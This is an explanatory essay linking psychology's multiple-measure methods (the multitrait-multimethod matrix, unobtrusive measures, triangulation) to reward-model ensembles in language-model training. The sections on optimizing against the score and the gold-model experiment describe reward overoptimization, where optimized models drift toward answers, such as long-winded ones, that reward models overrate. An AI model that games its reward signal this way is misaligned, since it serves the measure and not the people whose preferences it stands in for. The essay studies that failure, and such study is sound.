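# Multiple measures and reward-model ensembles: when diversity protects against shared error

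## Measures, errors and reward models

People cannot directly observe much of what they want to measure, such as a patient's anxiety or the quality of an essay, so researchers and managers rely on substitutes such as questionnaires, pulse rates, ratings and counts. Every substitute is wrong in some way. Since the 1950s, some social scientists have recommended using several substitutes with different faults and trusting what they agree on. Some engineers who train language models (the systems behind chatbots) now do something similar. They score a model's answers with several automatic judges, because training with one judge tends to favor answers that the judge mistakenly scores highly. Both practices rely on the hope that the measures will not all be wrong in the same way at the same time.

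### Constructs and operational definitions

Psychologists use the term "construct" for something they want to study but cannot observe. To study a construct, they choose something observable to stand in for it and specify exactly how to record it. This specification is called an operational definition. In a standard classroom example, which Green recounts in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (1992), a researcher might define anger operationally as loudness of voice or as blood pressure. Either measure makes a study possible, but neither is the same thing as anger, since people also shout to be heard across a noisy room, and coffee raises blood pressure.

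The idea came from physics, where it took a much stronger form. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, kept producing pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he declared that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes in detail, was length. We can measure a table with a ruler, but we have to measure the distance to the moon by the travel time of light. Bridgman considered these strictly two concepts, and he accepted a single name for them only as a convenience, where the two procedures gave the same numbers over the range in which both could be used.

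Psychologists who distrusted introspection adopted this doctrine. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as time since last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but the doctrine made that easy for others to forget. If hunger is defined as hours without food, the measure cannot be wrong. A sick rat that refuses to eat after twelve hours still counts as hungry. The philosopher Donald Gillies argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a method that defines a concept is valid by convention, which leaves nothing to check. Bridgman later complained that he had created a Frankenstein, and he conceded that his slogan went too far when people took it out of context.

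In *Unobtrusive Measures*, Webb, Campbell and colleagues (1966) argued that faith in operational definitions had let social scientists depend complacently on one class of measure, usually the interview or the questionnaire. Taken literally, Bridgman's rule should have made them more careful, since each new instrument brought a new concept with it. Their counterexample was the galvanometer, an instrument for detecting electric current. Its needle responds to gravity, inertia and friction as well as electricity, so designers counterweight it and set its axis in jeweled bearings until the reading reflects almost nothing but the current or voltage. Social scientists have no instrument compensated so well, and often do not know which disturbances they would need to compensate for.

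Campbell and Fiske (1959) had already named the remedy in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They contrasted the "single operationalism" then dominant in psychology with a multiple operationalism, in which the researcher measures one construct in at least two ways that are as different from each other as possible. This openly broke with Bridgman, because it assumes that two procedures can measure the same thing. They compared relying on a single measure to looking into a room with one eye through a fixed peephole. The observer cannot tell a cleverly distorted room from an ordinary one, because rooms of many shapes would cast the same image on the retina. A second viewpoint rules out most of those shapes.

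### Shared error and own error

Campbell and Fiske regarded every test as a union of a trait and a method, so that part of any score reflects the thing measured and part reflects the manner of measuring it. For a set of several measures it helps to split the unwanted part in two:

$$s_i = q + c + e_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score from measure $i$, and $q$ is true quality, the real amount of the construct (for a language model's answer, how good it really is). Shared error, $c$, is the mistake that all the measures make, so it has no subscript. Own error, $e_i$, is the part of measure $i$'s mistake that the others do not make.

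Three bathroom scales stand on a sloping floor that takes 2 kilograms off every reading. The scales also have individual errors of +0.5, −0.3 and +0.1 kilograms, so a person who weighs 70 kilograms would get readings of 68.5, 67.7 and 68.1. These lie within a kilogram of each other, but their average, 68.1, is 1.9 kilograms too low. Averaging nearly cancels the individual errors but doesn't reduce the error from the slope. How quickly averaging reduces individual errors in general depends on how they correlate. Thirty more scales on that floor would not help, and their close agreement might make matters worse by giving the owner more confidence in a wrong number.

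A hanging scale hooked to the door frame may have a slightly stretched spring, but the floor doesn't affect it. If it shows 70.4, the conflict with the other scales is a reason to look for a cause. The new reading doesn't settle the matter by itself, because three of the four scales share the same fault and the median of all four readings is 68.3. To address this problem, Webb and colleagues recommended weighting measures by how free each one is from known disturbances and how independent the measures are of similar biases. The example also shows where the equation simplifies. With the hanging scale included, the slope affects three of the four measures, so its error is neither fully shared nor specific to one measure. Most real sets of measures have partly shared errors like this.

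Campbell and Fiske made a related distinction between reliability and validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, while validity is shown by agreement between methods as different as possible. They placed the two on a continuum because methods can be more or less independent. Agreement among the three floor scales is therefore evidence of reliability, and only a comparison with something like the hanging scale can test validity.

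When people use scores to choose between candidates, the shared error $c$ can mislead them only if it differs from candidate to candidate. A slope that takes 2 kilograms off everybody's reading does not change who ranks heaviest. If every judge in an essay competition overrates long essays, though, $c$ varies with the essay and can change which one wins.

### Several measures of one thing, or measures of several things

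Unlike the scales, which all measure one quantity, many sets of measures cover several. A company's scorecard may list profit, customer satisfaction and staff training, and an engineer may add a reward for a summary's accuracy to one for its readability. In the notation above, each measure has its own $q_i$, and nobody expects the $q_i$ to be equal.

Disagreement among measures of the same construct means something different from disagreement among measures of different things. If two measures of anxiety disagree, at least one is inaccurate, or they are measuring different constructs. If profit rises while customer satisfaction falls, both figures may be correct. The average of several estimates of one quantity is another estimate of it, while a weighted sum of profit and satisfaction depends on a decision about how much of one to trade for the other. Combining measures can also hide the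 source of a correlation. Webb and colleagues observed that when an overall index correlates with an outside variable, a single component of the index is often responsible.

Multiple operationalism and most ensembles of reward models belong to the first kind, while scorecards and sums of separate rewards belong to the second. A scorecard may still protect against gaming if cheating on one measure shows up as damage on another, but it does so by covering more of what matters rather than by canceling errors in measuring any one item.

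### How a reward model learns to judge

Engineers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network starts from random numbers and learns to predict words in an enormous body of text. This stage is expensive and gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to a task by training it for a shorter time on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

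A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to judge. The engineers take a pretrained model, remove the part that outputs words and attach a part that outputs one number. The training examples are pairs. A person sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, use the standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model:

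$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big)$$

The reward $r$ depends on the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two gives about 88. Only the difference between scores matters, so a reward model could add ten points to every answer to some prompt and fit the data equally well. This is harmless with a single reward model, but the median or minimum of several is meaningless if each has its own arbitrary zero. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a training term that pulls the scores for each pair toward zero.

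The human labels are unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 percent. Any systematic error in the labels passes to every reward model trained on them, so the labels are one possible source of shared error, as is the pretrained model the reward models are built on.

The way engineers make the members of an ensemble differ therefore matters. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models from one pretrained model on identical data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. The seed altered the starting values of the scoring part and the order of the examples. This kind of ensemble, called a fine-tune ensemble, takes little compute. Eisenstein and colleagues also built pretrain ensembles, whose members start from separately pretrained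 models, each with its own starting values and its own sample of the text. These take far more compute, and their members still draw on the same text collection and the same human preferences.

Two answers reported by Eisenstein and colleagues closely match the two error terms. One was off topic but scored well with only one reward model, so the rest of the ensemble could lower its combined score. The other was long-winded and did not answer the question, but every reward model in the ensemble scored it as good.

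### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to improve answers with a reward model is best-of-*n*. The language model generates *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Raising *n* makes the selection stricter without changing the language model.

The other common way is reinforcement learning, which does change the language model. It produces an answer, receives the reward model's score, and shifts slightly toward answers that scored well, over thousands of steps. Left alone it can drift into strange text that happens to score highly, so engineers usually subtract a penalty. In the version that Coste and colleagues describe, the reward for answer $a$ to prompt $q$ becomes

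$$R(q,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid q)}$$

(in this formula $q$ is the prompt, no longer true quality). The fraction is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable loses about 0.23 points. The average of the fraction's logarithm over the current model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a model has moved. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model by keeping the language model close to the starting model. It does not correct the reward model, and it also holds back good changes.

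Pushing either method too hard causes overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Two older laws describe the same problem in human institutions. Goodhart's law, in the original wording that Manheim and Garrabrant quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), is that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The regularity may be genuine but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, as Steele explained in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (1999). Campbell's law, named after the same Donald Campbell, is that the more a social decision depends on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

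### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimization properly takes a very large number of human judgments, which cost money. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of answers, which produced 100,000 labels, and held back a tenth of these for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining labels but not on the gold scores themselves. Then they optimized answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

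It rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* the curve fits

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ (not the penalty weight above) governs how quickly the improvement decays. The formula puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this form from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then checked it on runs up to *n* = 60,000, where it held. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a similar kind, with a logarithm in place of the second $d$. Larger proxies and more training data postponed the decline. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance; it worked much like stopping early, although they cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings.

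The downturn says something about the errors. Suppose a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing high scorers would then partly mean choosing lucky noise, and the expected real gain would be the apparent gain multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

With equal variances, half of any apparent improvement is real. Noise of this sort would never make optimization harmful, since the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. The observed gold-score curves bend down, so such noise cannot fully explain them. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to optimization pushing answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy then keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In terms of the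 error model, the error grows in the direction of the search as optimization continues.

The gold set-up measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate substantially with one another. In their experiments, the proxies and the gold model all used the architecture of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. If that common background led them all to score some style of answer higher than people would, the experiment would count the extra score as true quality and record no error.

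## The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two measures can agree because both reflect the same real thing or because both have the same error, and a researcher cannot tell which from a single correlation between them. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.) Campbell and Fiske set out a procedure for separating the two explanations in the same paper in which they argued for multiple operationalism. The researcher measures several things, each in several ways, and correlates every measure with every other. The researcher then checks whether measures of the same thing agree more closely than measures of different things that use the same method.

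### Why two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske worked mostly with traits, which are lasting characteristics of people, such as honesty or sociability. The method of measurement also affects scores, through features that could appear in a test of something quite different, such as a multiple-choice format, a rater's generosity or a respondent's habit of agreeing with statements. Method variance is the variation in scores that these features cause.

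Nobody can detect shared method error with only one method. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated .63. He blamed a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person influences each separate judgment. His guess was reasonable but rested on common sense about how closely intelligence and voice ought to be related. If the teachers had also taken an intelligence test, Thorndike could have checked whether good voices still went with high intelligence.

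A study of attitudes by Burwen and Campbell, which Campbell and Fiske excerpt, shows how a single correlation can mislead. In interviews with 57 people, attitude toward one's father correlated .64 with attitude toward one's boss. This correlation probably reflected the interview more than any view of authority, though on its own it would seem to support the theory that people have a general attitude toward authority. In the same interviews, attitude toward the boss correlated even more highly, .76, with attitude toward peers, who have no authority. Burwen and Campbell also measured the attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits, and the interview and checklist measures of attitude toward the boss correlated −.10.

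Campbell and Fiske therefore asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. A measure has discriminant validity when it does not correlate with measures of things it is not meant to capture. They considered discriminant validity just as necessary, because anyone who proposes a new trait is claiming that it differs from the traits psychologists already recognize. But the evidence for discriminant validity is never complete. A researcher can show that a measure of social poise differs from a measure of aesthetic interests and still not know whether it differs from a measure of leadership.

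### The matrix cell by cell

Campbell and Fiske illustrated the procedure with invented numbers for three traits and three methods. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gives the example concrete labels. The traits are the self-esteem, self-disclosure and locus of control (roughly, how far a person feels in charge of events) of sixth-grade pupils, and the methods are a written test, teachers' ratings and parents' ratings. Here is the part of the matrix for the first two methods:

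| | Test: esteem | Test: disclosure | Test: control | Teacher: esteem | Teacher: disclosure | Teacher: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: esteem | (.89) | | | | | |
| Test: disclosure | .51 | (.89) | | | | |
| Test: control | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | |
| Teacher: esteem | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | |
| Teacher: disclosure | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | |
| Teacher: control | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) |

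The values in parentheses are reliabilities, which a researcher can estimate by giving the same test twice. The bold values are correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods, and Campbell and Fiske call them validity values. The triangle of .51, .38 and .37 shows the correlations between different traits on the written test, and the triangle of .68, .59 and .58 shows the same for the teachers' ratings. The other six values, from .09 to .22, are correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.

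Campbell and Fiske judge a matrix by four criteria:

1. Each validity value should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to encourage further study.
2. Each validity value should be higher than the values in its row and column that link measures sharing neither trait nor method.
3. A measure should correlate more highly with another method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measures of other traits.
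4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods the researcher uses.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the rest concern discriminant validity. The validity values of .57, .57 and .46 are high enough to meet the first. They also meet the second. Self-esteem's .57, for example, is well above the .22 and .09 in its row and the .22 and .11 in its column. Campbell and Fiske admitted that this requirement might seem too obvious to state, but found that published measures often failed it.

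The written test meets the third criterion for self-esteem, but the teachers' ratings do not. Self-esteem on the test correlates .57 with the teachers' ratings of self-esteem, against .51 and .38 with the other traits on the same test. The teachers' ratings of self-esteem, however, correlate .68 with their ratings of self-disclosure. A teacher's rating of a child's self-disclosure therefore predicts the teacher's rating of the child's self-esteem better than the child's score on a self-esteem test does. Campbell and Fiske thought this was probably the usual case. The matrix meets the fourth criterion, since self-esteem and self-disclosure are the most closely related pair of traits in every triangle.

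The same numbers give a rough estimate of method variance. Self-esteem on the written test correlates .51 with self-disclosure measured by the same method, but only .22 with self-disclosure measured by a different method. If the measures are about equally reliable, the shared method accounts for the difference of .29.

### How real measures did

Real data usually looked worse. T. L. Kelley and A. C. Krey published one of the earliest such matrices in 1934, using schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates and a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Campbell and Fiske reproduced the results for the four most valid of the eight traits:

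| Trait | Reliability, peer ratings | Reliability, association test | Same trait, both methods | Highest with another trait, across methods | Highest with another trait, peer ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | .82 | .28 | .13 | .14 | .76 |
| Honesty | .80 | .38 | .12 | .16 | .78 |
| Poise | .74 | .42 | .10 | .16 | .65 |
| School drive | .89 | .36 | .16 | .15 | .78 |

Only school drive has a validity value (.16) above its comparison values across methods. The children's ratings of honesty correlated .78 with their ratings of school drive, almost as high as the honesty ratings' reliability of .80, so the children seem to have recorded little more than one overall opinion of each classmate.

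The association test's validity values are low partly because a measure this unreliable cannot correlate highly with anything. The standard correction for random error divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Here it raises the four validity values only to between .18 and .28.

Method effects appeared in animal research as well as in people's opinions of each other. In a 1937 study of rats' drives, hunger and thirst scores from an activity wheel correlated .87, about as highly as repeated tests of hunger alone (.83) or thirst alone (.92).

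Campbell and Fiske said they had not gone looking for shockingly bad examples, and they then looked for a good one. They used ratings of 124 first-year clinical psychology students on 22 traits. The ratings came from the students themselves, from three teammates who had lived with each student for six days, and from the assessment staff. For 13 of the traits, the validity values were clearly better than chance in all three pairings of raters. Assertiveness and talkativeness were among the best, with validity values of .46 and .43 between self-ratings and teammates' ratings. But students' self-ratings of assertiveness correlated slightly more strongly, at .48, with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness. Campbell and Fiske considered these results typical of the best personality ratings psychology could then offer.

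### Agreement between similar methods

Validity values usually look better when the two methods are similar. In 1954 Borgatta published measures of popularity and expansiveness (a reputation for liking many people) for 125 people. Observers had rated both traits during a group discussion and again during role playing. The ratings from the two settings correlated .66 for popularity and .76 for expansiveness. On their own, these correlations would look like strong validation.

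In Borgatta's study, the same observers rated popularity and expansiveness together, as one task, in both the discussion and the role play. Popularity in one setting correlated .58 and .66 with expansiveness in the other, so measures of different traits agreed almost as well as measures of the same trait. Borgatta also measured popularity by having participants name the people they preferred as friends, and this count correlated only .25 and .24 with the observers' ratings. The close agreement between the two settings showed that the observers were consistent, which is reliability. If something about a person led the observers to overrate his popularity in the discussion, it could easily do so again in the role play.

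Brannick, Chan and colleagues (2010), in *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?*, report a panel discussion in which the psychologist Charles Lance put the problem into equations. In a simplified version, every score depends on its trait with strength $a$ and on its method with strength $b$, and the trait and method influences are unrelated to each other. If two traits correlate $\rho_T$ and two methods correlate $\rho_M$, the matrix contains

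$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{same trait, different methods:} &\quad a^2 + b^2\rho_M \\
\text{different traits, same method:} &\quad a^2\rho_T + b^2 \\
\text{different traits, different methods:} &\quad a^2\rho_T + b^2\rho_M
\end{aligned}
$$

Two methods correlate when the people whose scores are raised by one also tend to have their scores raised by the other. Lance's example of closely related methods is two parents reporting on their child's behavior. A written test and peer ratings should have little in common.

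Suppose $a^2$ is .40 and $b^2$ is .30. If the methods are unrelated, the validity value is .40. If the methods correlate .8, the validity value rises to .64, although neither measure is more accurate. The additional .24 is shared error, and two reward models with a common fault would agree more for the same reason.

Subtracting the last line from the first leaves $a^2(1-\rho_T)$, which contains no method term. This explains why Campbell and Fiske compare each validity value with correlations between different traits across the same two methods. If the methods overlap, both correlations rise by the same amount, and the difference still reflects the trait. Campbell and Fiske called this relative validity and thought it was perhaps all researchers could hope for in practice.

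In Campbell and Fiske's invented matrix, the teachers' and parents' ratings have the highest validity values, at .67, .66 and .58. However, different traits also correlate more strongly across these two methods, at .32 to .43, than across the test and the teachers' ratings, at .09 to .22. Campbell and Fiske described the validity values' advantage over these correlations as comparable in the two cases. By simple averages, the advantage is about .39 for the test and the teachers but only about .27 for the teachers and parents, so the pair of methods that agrees most provides less evidence about the individual traits.

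Something similar may have happened with the clinical psychology students. Validity values for the 22 traits averaged .43 between staff and teammates but only .21 between teammates and the students themselves. The staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own, though Campbell and Fiske doubted that this influenced them much. Staff and teammates were also both rating someone else, and both sets of ratings pooled three judges, which reduces random error. We cannot tell from the matrix alone how much each of these factors contributed to the higher agreement.

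### How much of a score comes from the method

The simplest way to estimate method variance is to apply the same subtractions to average correlations. Schmitt and Stults (1986), in *Methodology Review*, work through an example from King, Hunter and Schmidt, who had five raters judge employees on four aspects of job performance and treated each rater as a method. Correlations between ratings that shared neither rater nor aspect averaged .29. The average was .52 for ratings that shared only the rater and .42 for ratings that shared only the aspect. By this calculation, 29 percent of the variance comes from a general factor common to all the ratings, 23 percent (.52 minus .29) from the raters' halo effects and 13 percent (.42 minus .29) from the specific aspects of performance. The other 35 percent is random error and anything the calculation cannot separate from it.

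The general factor may be real all-round competence or a bias that all five raters share. Campbell and Fiske faced the same ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. Philip Vernon had estimated that 61 percent of the systematic variance came from a general factor, 21.5 percent from the form of the questions and 11.5 percent from their subject matter. The general factor could be skill picked up in industrial workshops. But both forms also used multiple-choice questions and machine-read answer sheets, and people differ in motivation and test-taking skill. An advantage that carried over from verbal to pictorial questions would count toward the general factor, so Campbell and Fiske treated the 21.5 percent as a very minimal estimate of the effect of test form.

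Later reviewers combined many matrices. Cote and Buckley (1987), in *Estimating Trait, Method, and Error Variance*, examined 70 published datasets and found that, on average, traits accounted for less than half of the variance in the measures, and method variance and random error accounted for the rest. Lance, Dawson and colleagues (2010), in *Method effects, measurement error, and substantive conclusions*, estimated method variance at 18 percent in organizational research, lower than earlier reviews had suggested.

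Lance and colleagues also found that method variance distorts the correlation between two constructs less than its size implies. A shared method raises the observed correlation, while random error lowers it, and in their data the two effects almost canceled. In the panel discussion, Lance cited a similar result for ratings of life satisfaction, where the observed correlations averaged .30 and the estimated correlations between the underlying satisfactions averaged .29. He added that nobody knows how widespread this cancellation is. It also helps little when scores are used to choose between people, because the two errors offset each other in the correlation but not in any one person's score.

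### From inspection to factor models

Campbell and Fiske expected researchers to judge a matrix by looking at it and considered summary statistics unnecessary at that stage. Schmitt and Stults list three early complaints. The criteria gave no measure of how well a matrix met them, and inspection mixed up random error with method variance. The criteria also rested on unstated assumptions, including that methods are uncorrelated and affect every trait equally. King and colleagues' averaging method gives numbers only for the matrix as a whole, so it cannot identify which measure is bad.

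Psychologists began using confirmatory factor analysis in about 1970. The researcher specifies in advance that each score depends on one unobserved trait factor, one unobserved method factor and a remainder. Software then estimates the strength of these influences, and the correlations among the traits and among the methods, by finding the values that best reproduce the observed matrix. In principle, the analysis shows how much of each measure's variance comes from the trait and how much from the method, even when the methods are correlated.

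In practice, attempts to estimate the full model often fail. The software may not converge on a solution, or it may return an impossible one, such as a negative variance. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that this happens even with simulated data designed to fit the model.

The simplified equations show part of the reason. Suppose the correlations are .55 for the same trait measured by different methods, .40 for different traits measured by the same method, and .20 for measures that share neither. In one solution, the traits are unrelated and the methods correlate .5, with the trait accounting for 35 percent of each score's variance and the method for 40 percent. In another, the methods are unrelated and the traits correlate about .36, with 55 percent for the trait and 20 percent for the method. Both reproduce all three correlations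 exactly, as do countless solutions in between, because the three equations have four unknowns. In real data, the strengths of the trait and method effects vary from measure to measure, which gives the software more information to distinguish between solutions. When they vary only a little, very different solutions still fit almost equally well.

The two solutions also differ on shared error. In the first, part of the .55 comes from a fault both methods share, while in the second all of it comes from the trait. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as good reason to think the traits are unrelated.

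Researchers therefore simplify the model. Some assume that the method factors are uncorrelated, which ignores the overlap between methods. Others drop one method factor, or drop them all and instead let the remainders of scores from the same method correlate. Marsh and colleagues report that even experts disagree about which version is best.

They propose keeping the criteria without trying to divide each score into trait and method. A researcher asks several questions for each combination of trait and method and fits one factor to each combination, which removes most random error. The next step is to test whether the correlations among these factors differ as Campbell and Fiske required, with a standard error for each difference. Because the model has no separate method factors, it rarely fails to converge.

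Marsh and colleagues tried this on 18,047 eighth-grade students from Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States, using school subjects in place of methods. They had data on five characteristics, including self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), motivation and achievement, in mathematics and four sciences. The same characteristic in different subjects correlated .43 on average, well above the .15 for different characteristics in different subjects. Different characteristics in the same subject correlated .39, so the third criterion held narrowly overall but not for mathematics.

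They also argue that researchers should read a matrix for both convergence and discrimination. Achievement scores in different subjects correlated between .68 and .82, which is excellent convergence for someone measuring general achievement but poor discrimination for someone who wants a biology test to measure biology in particular. The example is less informative about different kinds of instrument, since everything except achievement came from students' answers to similar questionnaire items. If some students tend to answer generously about everything, correcting for random error will not remove that tendency.

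### When two methods count as different

Using the matrix requires deciding which measures share a method, and critics object that nobody has defined "method". Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, examines the usual definition of a method effect, which is any variance in scores that the measuring procedure adds to the variance from the construct. He thinks this definition wrongly leaves out procedures that raise everyone's score equally, since they add no variance, and wrongly counts all random noise as a method effect.

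Campbell and Fiske recognized that what counts as a trait and what counts as a method depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Someone studying personality may want to remove the effect of people's tendency to agree with statements, while someone else may want to measure that tendency. They gave an example from Robert Thorndike's 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three of its subtests, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated only .23 to .31 with each other, which gave no support to social intelligence as a separate trait. Campbell and Fiske then rearranged the same correlations, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the methods. Correlations that had counted as method effects now counted as validity values and gave some support to comprehension (.48) and vocabulary (.47) as distinct abilities.

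Maul answers the objection from a realist position. If an attribute exists independently of the procedures for measuring it, a researcher could replace some features of a procedure and still measure the same attribute. On this view, the method consists of those incidental features. For instance, an employee's skill at resolving conflicts should be the same skill whether the employee, a colleague or a supervisor reports on it. Maul concedes that it is not always obvious which features are incidental, and that changing the method can sometimes change what a test measures.

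*Measuring Method Effects* gives another answer, that different research designs need different definitions of a method effect. When the methods are interchangeable, like several raters from one pool, a method effect is a rater's departure from what the whole pool has in common. When the methods differ in kind, like self-report and observation, a method effect exists only relative to another method that the researcher picks as a reference. With interchangeable raters, though, a bias that the whole pool shares would count as part of the trait.

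Paul Spector, another member of Brannick and colleagues' panel, calls the general idea an urban legend and would rather drop it. He argues that if self-report by itself inflated correlations, self-report measures would always correlate with each other, and many do not. He accepts that biases exist but ties them to particular combinations of method and construct, such as self-reports on sensitive topics, where people want to look good. For any two measures, he thinks the useful question is whether a specific bias affects both.

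Campbell and Fiske advised researchers to choose methods that they had no prior reason to think shared method variance. Where the trait made that impossible, they recommended varying the data source, the setting, the observers' role and the scoring as much as possible.

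## Unobtrusive measures and triangulation

Most of the methods in Campbell and Fiske's matrices required people to answer questions or give ratings. Seven years later, Campbell, Eugene Webb, Richard Schwartz and Lee Sechrest looked for measures that required neither. Their book, *Unobtrusive Measures*, uses some odd examples, such as counting whisky bottles in people's trash, to support an argument about combining measures. They wanted unobtrusive measures to supplement the interview.

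They asked for measures that share the component the researcher cares about but have "different patterns of irrelevant components". The error model from the first section can express this if we split the error by cause:

$$s_i = q + b_{i1}z_1 + b_{i2}z_2 + \dots$$

Each $z$ is an outside influence, and $b_{i1}$ is how strongly measure $i$ responds to the first of them. Every measure also responds to $q$, the thing we want to measure. Two measures have different patterns when their $b$ values differ. In the earlier example, the hanging scale had a $b$ of zero for the sloping floor.

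### Traces, archives and observation

The book groups its measures by data source. Physical traces are what people wear away or leave behind. The floor tiles around the hatching-chick exhibit at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry needed replacing every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere in the museum lasted for years. The rate of wear is therefore a measure of an exhibit's popularity. The whisky bottles are a trace that people left behind.

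Archives are records that someone other than the researcher keeps for another purpose. Some are kept continuously, and others are occasional or private. One study used library loans to study how the arrival of television affected a town's reading. Fiction loans fell, while nonfiction loans did not change.

In observation, the researcher watches people without questioning them, sometimes using hidden equipment. For example, an observer can measure how frightening a ghost story is by how much a circle of seated children shrinks as they listen.

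People who do not know they are being measured cannot adjust their behavior in response, which removes one bias that interviews and questionnaires share. Still, Webb and colleagues called the flaws of their own measures serious. For example, worn floor tiles can indicate that a museum exhibit is popular, but tiles also wear out faster near an entrance or where children shuffle their feet in a line.

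### Whisky in a dry town

The investigator who counted bottles wanted to know how much whisky people drank in a town that was officially dry. He looked in the ashcans. Suppose a second researcher interviews households in the same town, and a third obtains sales figures from the liquor stores just outside it. Each measure could go wrong in several ways:

| Source of error | Interviews | Empty bottles | Store sales |
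|---|---|---|---|
| People deny that they drink | too low | no effect | no effect |
| Heavy drinkers refuse the interview | too low | no effect | no effect |
| People hide their empties or dump them elsewhere | no effect | too low | no effect |
| People from other towns use the same stores | no effect | no effect | too high |
| People make whisky at home and reuse the jars | no effect | too low | too low |

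The bottle count provides a check on the first two errors in the interviews, because it doesn't depend on residents agreeing to talk or telling the truth. But it introduces two new errors, and it doesn't remove the cause of much of the error, which is that people in a dry town want to hide their drinking. A schoolteacher with a reputation to protect may both deny drinking and take the empties to the next county. The two methods work very differently, but both undercount drinking, and they do so most for the same people. If the researchers compared neighborhoods, the interviews and the bottle count could agree closely and still both rank a secretive neighborhood too low.

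Suppose the town drinks 100 bottles a week, and the estimates are 60 from interviews, 70 from ashcans and 130 from store sales. The two low figures are close together, and their average is 65. Including sales raises the average to about 87, but its accuracy depends on the sizes of the errors. It is safer to use the sales figure as an upper limit. If the bottle count can only be too low and the sales figure only too high, the true amount lies between 70 and 130, however large either error is. This fails if many people make their own whisky, since both figures could then be too low.

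Webb and colleagues also discuss correcting for an error directly, as economists do with seasonal adjustment. Retail sales rise every December because people buy presents and receive bonuses, so economists adjust for this before comparing December with other months. To make such a correction, the researcher must know about the disturbance and roughly how large it is. A second measure can expose a disturbance that nobody had thought of, as long as the disturbance does not affect both measures in the same way.

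The number of measures matters less than whether their errors differ. Webb and colleagues quote a remark that anybody would believe dog tracks in the mud over a hundred sworn witnesses who say that no dog passed. The witnesses could all have been looking the other way, or all be friends of the dog's owner, but neither would affect the tracks. Webb and colleagues think we should be confident in a claim that survives testing by several imperfect measures, but that this confidence depends partly on a reasonable belief that the sources of error have different effects. They offer no way to test that belief.

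### Triangulation and critical multiplism

The metaphor of triangulation comes from navigation and surveying, where sightings of known landmarks determine an unknown position. Jick (1979), in *Mixing Qualitative and Quantitative Methods*, applied it to organizational research. He studied employees' anxiety during a merger by combining questionnaires with interviews, observation and archival material. Following the sociologist Norman Denzin, he distinguished triangulation within one method, such as using several questionnaire scales for the same attitude, from triangulation between methods. Campbell and Fiske had earlier drawn a similar distinction between reliability and validity.

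Jick stated that triangulation assumes the methods do not share weaknesses or potential for bias. In a merger, for instance, employees who suspect that management will see their answers may understate their anxiety both on the questionnaire and in the interview.

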